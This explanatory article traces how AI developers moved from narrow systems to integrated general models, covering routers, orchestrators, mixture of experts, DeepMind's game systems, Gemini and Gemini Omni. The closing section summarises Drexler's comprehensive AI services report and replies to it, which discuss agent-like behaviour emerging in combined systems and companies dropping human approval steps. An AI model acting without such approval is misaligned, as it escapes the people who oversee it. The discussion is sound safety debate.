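# How large AI developers move from separate products to integrated general systems

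## Four ways to combine AI capabilities, and what an outsider can observe

Large AI developers began with separate systems for separate tasks, such as playing a board game, translating text or recognising objects in photographs. The assistants they sell today write prose and computer code, search the web, make pictures and video, and hand parts of a job to other software. A company can build such an assistant by training one model to do many things, writing software that directs several models, or putting existing products into one app. The result may look much the same to users in each case, and the companies publish only part of how it works.

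Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic makes Claude. Meta, Microsoft and xAI also offer assistants.

### Narrow systems and general models

A narrow system is an AI system built and trained for one task or one family of tasks. A general model is a single trained model that handles many kinds of tasks without being rebuilt for each.

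Most systems fall between the extremes. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a scale from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5, the entire range of human cognitive tasks. They place AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, at G.1 because it masters only that game. A Waymo self-driving car gets G.2 because driving involves several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 gets G.3 because it translates, gives advice and retrieves information. These ratings are their judgements, not measurements. They offered the scale as a correction to an earlier Google DeepMind framework, in which Morris and colleagues sorted systems into only "narrow" and "general".

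Other researchers have tried to measure generality numerically. *A Definition of AGI* (2025; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) compares models with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Newer models have since replaced both, and the overall scores matter less here than how uneven the models' abilities were. Both did well on tasks that required knowledge but very badly at storing long-term memories. The proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) criticizes existing tests for covering too little of human cognition and lacking sound comparisons with people.

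None of these scales shows how a company built its system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, notes that Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. A system could therefore earn the same score whether it contained one model or ten. The definition of a general model used above is stricter because it requires a single set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

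### One request, carried out in four ways

Suppose a user asks an AI to find out who sells electric cargo bikes in Germany and at what prices, put the figures in a spreadsheet, and make a short video presenting them.

Joint training combines capabilities by training one set of weights on many kinds of data and task. The whole request then goes to one model, whose weights determine what it writes about the market, how it lays out the table and what appears in each frame of the video. No outside component makes any choice. The developer made the important choices months earlier, when it selected the training data. The model has no bike prices from after that data ends, so even a fully jointly trained model would need a search engine to find current ones. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) lists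 fixed knowledge among the limits that a larger model does not remove.

A router is a component that reads a request and chooses one of several models to answer it, before any model has started work. It cannot divide a request between models, so it is poorly suited to the cargo-bike request. If it classifies the request as research, it sends everything to a text model, which can produce the table but not the video. If it picks a video model, the user gets a clip with unreliable prices.

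Routers are mainly used to save money. Gravara and colleagues ran eight models on 100 school mathematics problems and found that a small, cheap model, Llama 3.2-3B, solved 78% of them. The rest needed models that cost up to a hundred times as much per question. A router that sends the easy problems to the cheap model avoids most of that cost, but it loses accuracy whenever it sends a hard problem there too. A cascade sends every question to the cheap model first and calls an expensive one only if a scoring step rejects the answer, so hard questions incur the cost of both models. OpenAI put a router into ChatGPT with GPT-5 in 2025.

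An orchestrator is a model or program that splits a task, assigns the parts to models or tools, and combines the results. For the cargo bikes, it would start with the market research, because everything else depends on it. It would then build the table with a spreadsheet program, write a script from the table, and pass the script to a video model. The orchestrator chooses the order of the steps, the component for each step and the information each component receives, and it judges whether each result is good enough to continue. The video model determines only how the clip looks. A wrong price in the research will appear in both the spreadsheet and the video unless the orchestrator checks for it.

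A product merger puts formerly separate services behind one app, account or interface, regardless of which models run underneath. Google's Gemini agent of October 2026, for example, brought separate products together. In the simplest version, the user transfers work between features herself, which an orchestrator would otherwise do. She might export research findings to a spreadsheet, then paste the figures into the video feature. A merged app can also have a router or an orchestrator underneath, and either can direct jointly trained models, so one product may combine capabilities in all four ways.

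### Tool calls, sub-agents and the harness

A model needs a tool call to search the web or run a spreadsheet program. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and other software carries out. The developer first gives the model a list of available tools and the format for requesting each one. To search the web, for instance, the model writes the name of a search engine and the query "cargo bike prices Germany". Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then continues from there and may call another tool.

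The harness is the software that manages the model's context (the text and other material the model can use at one time), its tools and its repeated calls. The same model can finish jobs in a better harness that it would otherwise abandon, so it is hard to credit a result to the model alone.

A sub-agent is a model instance that an orchestrator starts for one part of a task. In the cargo-bike example, an orchestrator might start one sub-agent per manufacturer, each with its own context, and collect a short summary from each. All of them may run on the same weights as the orchestrator, so an app that shows ten agents may contain a single model.

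Researchers call an assembly of this kind a compound AI system. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term to a post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research and writes such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the language models, C is the other components, such as search engines and tools, and D is the design that connects them. By this definition, training alone does not make a compound system, because it changes the model without adding other components. A jointly trained model becomes part of a compound system once a developer connects it to a search engine.

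The case for compound systems rests partly on cost. In three case studies, on object detection, question answering and mathematics, Gravara and colleagues' compound systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of a single large model's accuracy, while cutting waiting time by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%. Gravara and colleagues also object that a single model spends the same computation on easy and hard requests. This objection is weaker now that models have adjustable reasoning effort, meaning how much computation a model spends thinking before it answers. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has an optional Deep Think mode for complex problems.

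### Why a mixture-of-experts model is one model

Many large language models, including Gemini, use a design called mixture of experts. Despite the name, each is a single model rather than a set of specialist products under an orchestrator.

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text, and passes each one through a stack of layers. In an ordinary model every token uses all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer instead contains many small networks side by side, the experts, and a gate that picks a few of them for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the calculation. The gate multiplies the token's representation x by a learned matrix, which yields a score h_i(x) for each expert i. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

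g_i(x) = exp(h_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(h_j(x))

Only the k experts with the largest weights process the token. The layer's output is the weighted sum of their results:

y = Σ g_i(x) · E_i(x), over the k selected experts

The next such layer selects again from its own experts. Engineers also call the gate a router, so it can be confused with the kind of router that picks one model for a whole request.

One version of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, has 25.2 billion parameters and uses about 3.8 billion of them for each token, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. Each mixture-of-experts layer selects eight of 128 experts for each token and adds one that all tokens share. That allows about 1.4 trillion sets of eight in a single layer, and the selection can change from one word of the cargo-bike report to the next. The developer trains the gate and the experts together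 as one network. No expert can take a request or return an answer by itself, so a company could not sell one as a product.

The experts do not divide the work by subject in the way their name implies. For each expert in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 text features that best predicted when it would be active and grouped them by meaning. A subject specialist's features should all fall into one group, while a random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. The average expert's features covered 11.3 groups. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes more coherent experts, but with very narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Earlier work reviewed in *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) also found only a weak match between experts and human subject areas, although some early multilingual models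 had experts that favoured particular languages.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), however, reports that for every subject domain and layer examined, some experts have a larger share of their specialised neurons tied to that domain than the layer does overall. These experts therefore have subject preferences, but they are still parts of one jointly trained network.

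### What an outsider can observe

A single chat window shows only that the developer has merged its products. The other three ways of combining capabilities leave different signs, and each can be mistaken for something else.

| Way of combining | What would show it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Released weights, or a technical paper that describes one network trained on several kinds of data | One model name that returns several kinds of output |
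| Router | Documentation of automatic model choice, or a reply that names the model used | Answers that vary in speed or quality |
| Orchestrator | Logs of tool calls and sub-agents, or documentation of how they work | A long task that the app completes without help |
| Product merger | One app, account or interface for formerly separate services | A shared brand name |

Released weights are the best evidence, because anyone can download them, count the parameters and record which experts a token activates. Outside researchers were able to study gpt-oss-20b this way. Developers keep the weights of most flagship models private, so the next best source for those is a technical paper. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts networks that accept text, images and audio. Google is describing its own product, but the description is specific and supports a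 claim of joint training. Such papers can still omit a great deal. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) points out that Google has not disclosed how it organised the experts in Gemini 1.5.

Model cards and system cards, which developers publish with a release, usually contain less about training but are more useful for identifying a model's inputs and outputs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and only text as output. If an app built on that model returns a video, another component must have made it. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* still had separate entries for Gemini 4 Argon, the Gemini Omni video model, the Nano Banana image model and the Lyria music model. Counting entries does not give the number of models, because one card covers four Gemini audio variants. Models with separate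 cards may also share much of their training.

The documentation of an API, the interface through which other programs use a model, is about as reliable as the model card on inputs and outputs. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* page, like the card, lists tool calls as supported and image and audio generation as not supported. Tests of the API's behaviour are less conclusive, because an outsider who sends the same questions every week can detect a change but can rarely identify the cause. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) warns that a provider can unilaterally replace the model behind an API. It cites an old case in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public record of what had changed. New weights, a new router or a change to the hidden instructions could each produce such a fall.

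Help pages are weaker evidence. They can establish that an app switches models automatically if the company states this outright, but their writers simplify for customers and seldom explain how the switching works. Prices are weaker still. Separate rates for text and video show that a company meters the two separately, which it might do even if one model produced both. A single subscription shows only that the company bills for them together.

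Executives' statements and launch announcements are good evidence of what a company intends. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presented a model that could "create anything from any input", starting with video. The first version, released in May 2026, produced video with sound, and Google promised image and audio output later.

Public sources on Gemini Omni suggest joint training, but they leave open whether the model is a new network or parts of older ones that Google joined and trained further. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* documentation describes video output alongside text "in a single model", and the card for the first version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash*, lists text, images, audio and video as training data. But the card also describes Omni as a combination of Gemini's intelligence with Google's generative media models, which could mean either. Google DeepMind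 stated that Gemini 3 Pro was not a modification of an earlier model, but the Omni card has no such statement. Press reports can sometimes fill a gap like this when a journalist has documents or inside sources, but The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* could report only that Google had not disclosed how Omni's architecture relates to that of Veo 3, its earlier video model.

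## From one system per task to one model for many, 2013 to 2026

AI developers made their learning methods general several years before they made any single trained model general. Each new game-playing program from DeepMind, for example, needed less hand-built knowledge than the last, but every game still had its own trained weights.

### Game systems: one algorithm, many sets of weights

DeepMind was a small London company when Mnih and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600 console. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015) they extended the work to 49 games. Their program, DQN, received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the list of available actions. For each screen s and action a, its network estimates Q(s, a), the total score the program can expect after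 taking that action. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the number of points just scored, s′ is the next screen, the maximum runs over the next possible actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later points count for less.

Mnih and colleagues used the same learning rule, network design and settings for all 49 games, and DQN exceeded 75% of a professional games tester's score in 29 of them. But they trained a new network from random weights for each game, so what the program learned in Breakout did not carry over to Pong. Each network trained on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play.

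AlphaGo was more specialised. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver and colleagues, 2016) describes how it was trained. A policy network learned to predict experts' moves from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. A separate value network estimated who would win from a given position. During a match, the policy network proposed plausible moves, a tree search followed them several turns ahead, and the value network helped judge the positions the search reached. The networks also received hand-chosen information about Go, such as how many empty points surrounded a group of stones. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016.

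Two years later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018) dispensed with both the human games and the Go-specific features. Its program, AlphaZero, started with the rules and random play. A single network took a position and returned p, a probability for each move, and v, a prediction of the result. The program ran a search before each move, and when the game ended, training adjusted the network to reduce

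(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. Here z is the actual result and π records how often the search explored each move. The network therefore learned to predict the winner and to propose at once the moves that the search had needed hundreds of simulations to find. A better network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

AlphaZero's training procedure worked for chess, shogi and Go. In a 1,000-game match against the leading chess program Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost six. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, for about nine hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go. The chess network could not accept a Go position as input because the two games differ in board size and number of possible moves.

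AlphaZero still needed the rules, because its search used them to work out what position each move would lead to. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) introduced MuZero, which removed that requirement. One part of MuZero's network turns the current screen or board into an internal state. A second part takes a state and an action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A third part predicts good moves and the likely outcome. The search runs entirely on these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari games.

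| System | What DeepMind supplied for each game | What stayed the same across games | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | Screen, score, available actions | Algorithm, network design, settings | One network per game |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules, human games, Go-specific features | Not applicable | Go only |
| AlphaZero (2018) | Rules | Algorithm, most settings | One network per game |
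| MuZero (2020) | Legal moves in the current position, score or result | Algorithm, including how it learns to predict the game | One network per game |

Espeholt and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), in *IMPALA*, trained a single network on 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores zero and a human tester scores 100%, it reached a median of 59.7%, while separate networks trained by the same method reached 191.8%. But on 30 tasks set in a shared three-dimensional world, the joint network did better than the separate ones, possibly because those tasks have walls, objects and movement in common, while two Atari games may share almost nothing on the screen. Whether learning one task helps with another remained a question in later attempts to build a general model.

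### Separate products at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's releases of 2021 and 2022 also shared a method but had separate weights. All of them used the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that processes sequences of tokens.

OpenAI made Codex, which wrote computer code, by training a GPT language model further on public code from GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reported that Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems, while GPT-3 solved none. For DALL·E, which made pictures from captions, Ramesh and colleagues (*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, 2021) represented each example as up to 256 text tokens followed by 1,024 image tokens, and trained a 12-billion-parameter transformer to continue the sequence. Whisper, released in September 2022, transcribed speech after training on 680,000 hours of recordings.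 It could also identify languages and translate speech into English, but it could not answer questions about a recording.

Google's products, which had far more users, were similarly divided. Translate handled text, Photos recognised people and objects in pictures, and Assistant answered spoken requests with a chain of speech and language components. Google did some joint training within these products. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson et al., 2017) describes a single network that handled several languages, using a marker added to each sentence to name the target language. The network could translate from Portuguese to Spanish after training only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, which showed that learning could transfer between tasks, although only within translation.

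DALL·E had meanwhile shown that a transformer could treat words and pictures as parts of one sequence. DeepMind's next step was to add actions.

### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes Gato, a single transformer trained on 604 tasks. Gato could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same 1.2 billion parameters. DeepMind kept the model small, even for 2022, so that it could respond quickly enough to control the robot.

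A transformer needs its input as a sequence, so Reed and colleagues converted each kind of data in a different way:

- They split text into word pieces and gave each piece a number from 0 to 31,999.
- They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. A small network turned each square into a vector, the list of numbers that the transformer uses to represent a token.
- They wrote button presses and other discrete actions as whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
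- They rescaled continuous values, such as the angle of a robot's joint, to lie between −1 and 1, divided that range into 1,024 equal steps, and numbered the steps from 32,000. A value in the middle of the range became token 32,512.

For a robot task, the sequence contains, in order, the camera image and joint positions, a separator, the action the robot took, and the next image. To use the trained model, the developers give Gato the current observation, and it predicts the tokens of the next action. They convert these tokens back into numbers for the motors, the robot moves, and they add the new observation to the end of the sequence. At the start of a task, they can also prompt Gato with a recorded demonstration to indicate which task it should perform.

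Gato took images as input but learned to predict only text and actions, so it could describe a picture but not generate one.

Gato also learned almost entirely by imitation. Its control data came mainly from specialist reinforcement learning agents, each good at one task or a few. Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for the expert's performance. It exceeded 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. In Atari, it matched or beat the average human score on 23 games. In the robot test with unfamiliar shapes, it stacked blocks successfully about half the time, roughly as often as a specialist model.

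These results showed that one set of weights could hold hundreds of different skills. Nando de Freitas, who worked on Gato, argued on Twitter soon after its release that reaching general AI was now a matter of scale. The objection was that Gato might be a collection of separate skills stored in the same weights. If learning one skill did not improve the others, a single model would have little advantage over 604 small ones, apart from convenience.

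Reed and colleagues' own experiments gave the objection some support. A version trained only on Atari reached human level on 44 games, almost twice as many as the general model. They also tested smaller versions of Gato on four tasks held out of training, giving each version a limited number of demonstrations. Earlier training on the full mixture helped on some of the tasks but not on the Atari game Boxing. The Atari comparison does not rule out transfer, because the general model spent most of its training and capacity on other tasks, but it shows that any transfer was too weak to make up for that.

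Larger models soon gave better evidence. In *PaLM-E*, Driess and colleagues (2023) fed images and robot sensor readings into a Google language model and trained versions with up to 562 billion parameters. The model planned robot tasks better when it was trained on general image and language data as well as robot data than when it was trained on robot data alone. PaLM-E had an advantage over Gato because it started from a language model that had already learned a great deal from text. It came mostly from Google's own AI groups, which were then still separate from DeepMind.

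### Google combines its laboratories

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 but left it largely independent of Google Brain, the research team Google had founded in 2011. By 2022 the two groups were training competing language models with separate staff and computing budgets. ChatGPT's success at the end of that year made the duplication harder to justify.

On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that Brain and DeepMind would merge into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. The first major project Pichai gave him, which became Gemini, was a series of multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images.

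Google later moved research and product teams into the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind. In April 2024 Pichai moved the Google Research teams that build models there. In October 2024 he added the team behind the Gemini app, and said this would speed up the release of new models and the use of feedback from the app. The developers of Google AI Studio and the Gemini API followed in early 2025.

Sharing a laboratory changed what Google needed its models to do. In Cognitive Revolution's *The Model Eats the Scaffolding* (2026), Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on the Gemini models, described an effort since Gemini 3 to put the same model into all of Google's products. Gemini 3.5 Flash went into the Gemini app, the AI Mode of Google Search and the company's coding tools, which might have had separate systems ten years earlier.

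Logan Kilpatrick, also of Google DeepMind, told Cognitive Revolution that the work had become harder because one model now has to suit search users, programmers and business customers at once. Doshi added that Google's live tests in Search and the app show users reacting badly to slower answers even when they are much better. Google therefore keeps several sizes of Gemini and trains the smaller ones partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

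### What "natively multimodal" means

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023 and called them natively multimodal. Its announcement, *Introducing Gemini* (2023), contrasted this approach with the usual practice of training separate components for different kinds of data and then joining them.

Developers commonly joined models in two ways. The first was a chain, in which one trained model passes text to another. For example, a captioning model describes a photograph and a language model answers questions about the description. The language model never receives the photograph, so it cannot recover a detail that the caption left out. The second was to connect the models internally. At DeepMind, Alayrac and colleagues (2022) built *Flamingo* by training new layers between an image model and a 70-billion-parameter language model while keeping the weights of both fixed. The language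 model then received visual information directly, but its own weights had not been trained on images.

Google trained Gemini on text, images, audio and video together from the beginning of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. Every kind of data could therefore shape the same weights. According to the technical report *Gemini* (2023), this "native" multimodal model still received sound as features from Google's Universal Speech Model, an existing speech system.

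### The voice pipeline as an example

The practical difference is easiest to see in speech. OpenAI added voice conversations to ChatGPT in September 2023 by connecting three models. Suppose a user sighs and says, "Great, another meeting." The steps were as follows:

1. Whisper converted the recording into the words "Great, another meeting."
2. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 read those words and wrote a reply.
3. A speech model read the reply aloud.

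The first step removed the sigh, so GPT-4 received only the written words and could easily interpret them as good news. Accents, background noise and the number of people in the room were also lost. GPT-4 wrote the reply but had no direct control over how the speech model delivered it.

*Hello GPT-4o* (May 2024) reports that the chain of separate models took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained as one network across text, images and audio, took 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best. On average, it was about 17 times as fast as the GPT-4 chain.

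| System | Models involved | Average delay | What reaches the model that writes the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT voice with GPT-3.5 | Three | 2.8 seconds | A transcript |
| ChatGPT voice with GPT-4 | Three | 5.4 seconds | A transcript |
| GPT-4o | One | 0.32 seconds | The sound itself |

Joint training explains only part of the improvement. If the two chains used the same speech components, the 2.6-second difference between them came from GPT-4 being slower than GPT-3.5. GPT-4o was also faster than GPT-4 on text alone. Engineers can also make a chain respond sooner, for instance by having it speak the first sentence while the language model writes the second. OpenAI's figures therefore compare three particular products, and a better chain would have narrowed the gap. The loss of tone is the stronger argument for a joint model, because even a faster chain would leave the sigh out of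 the transcript.

A chain has advantages too. Its developers can replace one component without retraining the others, and they can read the text that passes between them. Its speech model is also limited to the voices it already has. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that GPT-4o, a single jointly trained model, had in rare cases during testing unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI responded by allowing only preset voices and running a second model, a classifier, that stops the output if the voice changes.

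### Abilities that products left out

A model can have abilities that the product built on it does not offer. The 2023 Gemini report described models that could produce images as well as text, but when Google added image generation to its chatbot in February 2024, it used a separate model, Imagen 2. OpenAI announced GPT-4o as a model that could produce images, but ChatGPT kept generating them with a separate model, DALL·E 3, until March 2025.

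Google made more of these outputs available with Gemini 2.0 Flash, released experimentally in December 2024. At a press briefing, Google product managers had the model produce a recipe with pictures among the steps, as TechTarget's *Devs get first look at next Google Gemini model* reported. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told TechTarget that most competing products switched between models to do this. He did not think the difference mattered much for most buyers, since a router could send each request to a suitable model. He saw more value in a single model for companies that allow only one approved model.

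Thurai's argument works well for separate requests but less well for the illustrated recipe, in which the third picture should show the same pan as the second. A separate image model can keep the pan consistent only if it receives the earlier picture or a very good description of it.

Google still calls models "natively multimodal" based on the types of input they accept, even if they produce only text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) applies the term to a model that accepts text, images, audio and video but returns only text.

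### Hassabis's plan to add AlphaGo's methods

In June 2023, while Gemini was still in training, Hassabis told Will Knight of *Wired* that it would be "combining some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. Knight reported that the aim was to give Gemini new abilities such as planning and problem solving.

AlphaGo's design suggests how this could work. A language model would replace the policy network and propose several possible next steps in an argument or a program. A second model would replace the value network and estimate which steps were likely to lead to a correct answer, and a search would then focus on those steps. The second model would be harder to train for tasks such as writing a business plan, which have no clear test of success. AlphaGo's value network had reliable results to learn from because a game of Go ends with a clear winner,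 and a mathematical proof or a computer program can also be right or wrong.

This may be why the early results came from programming and mathematics. AlphaCode 2, which Google released with the first Gemini models, used Gemini to write up to a million candidate programs for a competition problem. It discarded those that failed the example tests, grouped the rest by behaviour, and used another Gemini model to score what remained. Selecting among complete answers is simpler than AlphaGo's move-by-move search. AlphaProof, a 2024 mathematics system, came closer to AlphaGo's approach by applying AlphaZero's training method to formal proofs.

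The general Gemini models adopted the training half of the idea, reinforcement learning. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report describes using it to teach models to reason for longer before they answer. Neither that report nor the 2023 one describes a tree search like AlphaGo's inside the model. Hassabis accurately described where Google's research was heading, but his statement is not evidence that the 2023 Gemini contained any part of AlphaGo.

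### Gemini Omni

When Google announced Gemini Omni at its I/O conference in May 2026, Hassabis said the model drew on three of the company's generative systems: Veo for video, Nano Banana for creating and editing images, and Genie for interactive worlds, according to Mint's *Google I/O 2026* (2026). He presented Omni as the reward for making Gemini multimodal from the start, which he called "a harder path".

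Most of the public evidence suggests that Omni is one model rather than several older ones working together. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the first version as "a transformer-based model" and mentions no second generator. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* documentation and the later page for version 1.1 both use the phrase "single model". MediaPost's *Google I/O Reframes Gemini, Nods To New Model* paraphrases Hassabis as saying that Google's earlier video and image systems had different architectures and that Omni uses one model instead.

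Google DeepMind researcher Dumitru Erhan said on a conference panel that his team's model generates picture and sound together, according to AI Engineer's *Generative Media Beyond the Demo* (2026). A chain of separate models would make a silent video first and then fit speech to the lips. Erhan said the team avoided this because a person speaking is one event that causes both the movement and the sound, so a model that learns them together can learn how they match. The same reasoning led OpenAI to train GPT-4o on sound directly.

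None of this settles how Google made the model. Pichai's keynote, in Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), repeated the model card's ambiguous wording about combining Gemini with generative media models. At least three procedures would fit it:

- Google could have trained a new network from random weights on all the kinds of data that it had previously used for Gemini and Veo.
- It could have taken an existing Gemini model, attached a video generator derived from Veo, and trained the two further as one network. This would resemble Flamingo, except that the original weights would probably change.
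- It could have used the older models as teachers. Gemini could write detailed captions for the training videos, and Veo could supply examples, without any of their weights entering Omni.

The model card hints at the third procedure by mentioning that Google used varied synthetic captions in training, but it does not name the system that wrote them. The procedures are also compatible with one another. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from the same month, names Gemini 3 Flash as its base, but the Omni card names no base. Google's pages therefore support the claim that Omni runs as a single model, but they do not establish whether Google trained it jointly from the start or assembled it from parts of earlier models.

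Google's documents are inconsistent about what the first version of Omni could produce. In its launch post, Google promised image and audio output for later, while its text of the keynote promised image and text. The model card lists only video with sound as output, but Google Cloud also lists text. The card includes image generation among the abilities Google planned to evaluate, which suggests that the model could already make still images that the apps did not offer. Google did disclose one such restriction in the card, which states that Omni can change what people say in an existing video but that Google had disabled this until it understood the risks better.

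Omni did not replace the models whose abilities it was supposed to combine. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* product page still lists Veo, Genie and Nano Banana separately in its menu. On the day it announced Omni, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash, which cannot produce video, the default in the Gemini app. Doshi told Cognitive Revolution that Flash was for programming and other multi-step work, while Omni was the first stage of a model with "all modalities in and all modalities out". In November 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced improvements to Omni as a video model, including 15-second clips, better consistency and a 30% lower price.

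The panel gave two reasons for keeping separate models, according to AI Engineer. Erhan's was that a fast, cheap image model needs different training and different hardware to run on than a model that makes 30 seconds of high-resolution video. He thought the models might converge within five years but expected specialised ones to remain for the next six months. He also said no model yet excelled at both understanding and generating media.

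Nicole Brichtova, who works on Google's image and video products, returned to the objection critics had made to Gato, that training tasks together is worthwhile only if learning one improves another. The panel considered the benefit clear for images and video, and for video and sound, but much less obvious for programming and video, where joint training might waste computing power.

Their colleague Shane Gu expected the models to merge eventually. He saw the choice between one model and an agent that coordinates several as an engineering question, to be worked out step by step. He said there was already a lot to gain from software that connects Gemini's understanding of images and video to Omni's ability to generate them.

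## The forecast that general capability would come from combined services, 2019 to 2026

Researchers debated whether one AI model would outperform several coordinated ones long before Google faced that choice with Omni. Earlier writing about advanced AI usually assumed a single system with its own goals that would become more capable by improving itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer K. Eric Drexler instead expected general capability to come from a growing collection of specialised AI services that together could do almost any task. He called this model comprehensive AI services.

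The report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2. Most useful AI systems were still narrow.

### Drexler's four premises

Drexler thought forecasts should start from the research and development that produces AI systems rather than from an idealised rational mind. A team picks a task, designs a system, trains it, tests it, releases it and improves it using feedback. He also separated learning from competence. A translation program can go on translating after its developers have stopped training it, so a highly capable system need not keep changing itself.

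Drexler's second premise was that a service does a defined task with limited time and computing power. He gave the example of a superhuman translator, which might need to know a great deal about law, medicine and history, but whose job ends when it has produced the text. He concluded that a system can have very broad knowledge without having broad aims.

The third premise was that people can combine services. For example, if a city wants a new bridge, one service could propose designs, another calculate the loads, another estimate the costs and another look for faults, and the city's engineers would choose among the results. Drexler also suggested a kind of router to find the right service for an unfamiliar task. It would represent tasks and services as points in the same mathematical space and send each request to the services nearest to it.

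Drexler argued that a combination of services need not behave like one large agent. Decision theorists describe a rational agent as one whose choices maximise the expected value of a single function that scores every outcome. A system made of such agents need not have such a function of its own. For example, one service may score well by proposing cheap bridges and another by finding faults in them, but the pair may not consistently pursue any single aim.

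The last premise was that AI development is itself a set of tasks that AI services can gradually take over. If the city needed a service to predict how a new kind of concrete will age, and none existed, development services could collect the data and then design, train and test a network. The range of services would then widen without a general agent at the centre. Better services would also speed up development, so AI could still improve itself very quickly, but through the whole development process rather than through one system rewriting its own code.

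Drexler meant this as both a forecast and a recommendation. He expected developers to build services because general agents would offer them no compelling extra value, and he thought services would be safer. The recommendation could be right even if the forecast is wrong, because companies may build general agents whether or not they need them. Drexler also thought services carried risks, such as helping someone build a dangerous agent, and he wanted more research into how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging in a combined system.

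### The case for a single agent

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agent AIs, which act for themselves, would outcompete tool AIs, which give information to a person who then acts. He expected agents to win commercially because they do not have to wait for a person. He also expected them to become better at reasoning, because a system that can choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and when to look something up.

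Some of Drexler's services would be agents too, within the limits of a task. But Branwen's argument also applies to those limits, because every approval step takes time, and a company that removes one may gain an advantage over a company that keeps it.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He accepted much of the short-term forecast, including that services might well replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs before any single system could do nearly all of them. His doubts were about the longer term. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, but weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

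Ngo's main reason was that many complex tasks do not divide neatly. To write his reply, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepted that a trained network may develop its own internal modules, but he objected to requiring that people specify the modules, or even understand them, because networks trained as a whole were already outperforming systems with parts designed by people.

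Ngo added that people use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks. If a hundred services need to understand language and reason about causes, it may be cheaper to build those abilities once. A unified system might also learn a new task quickly from a little experience, whereas a collection of services would need a new service for it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had also summarised the report, and Ngo broadly agreed with most of his points.

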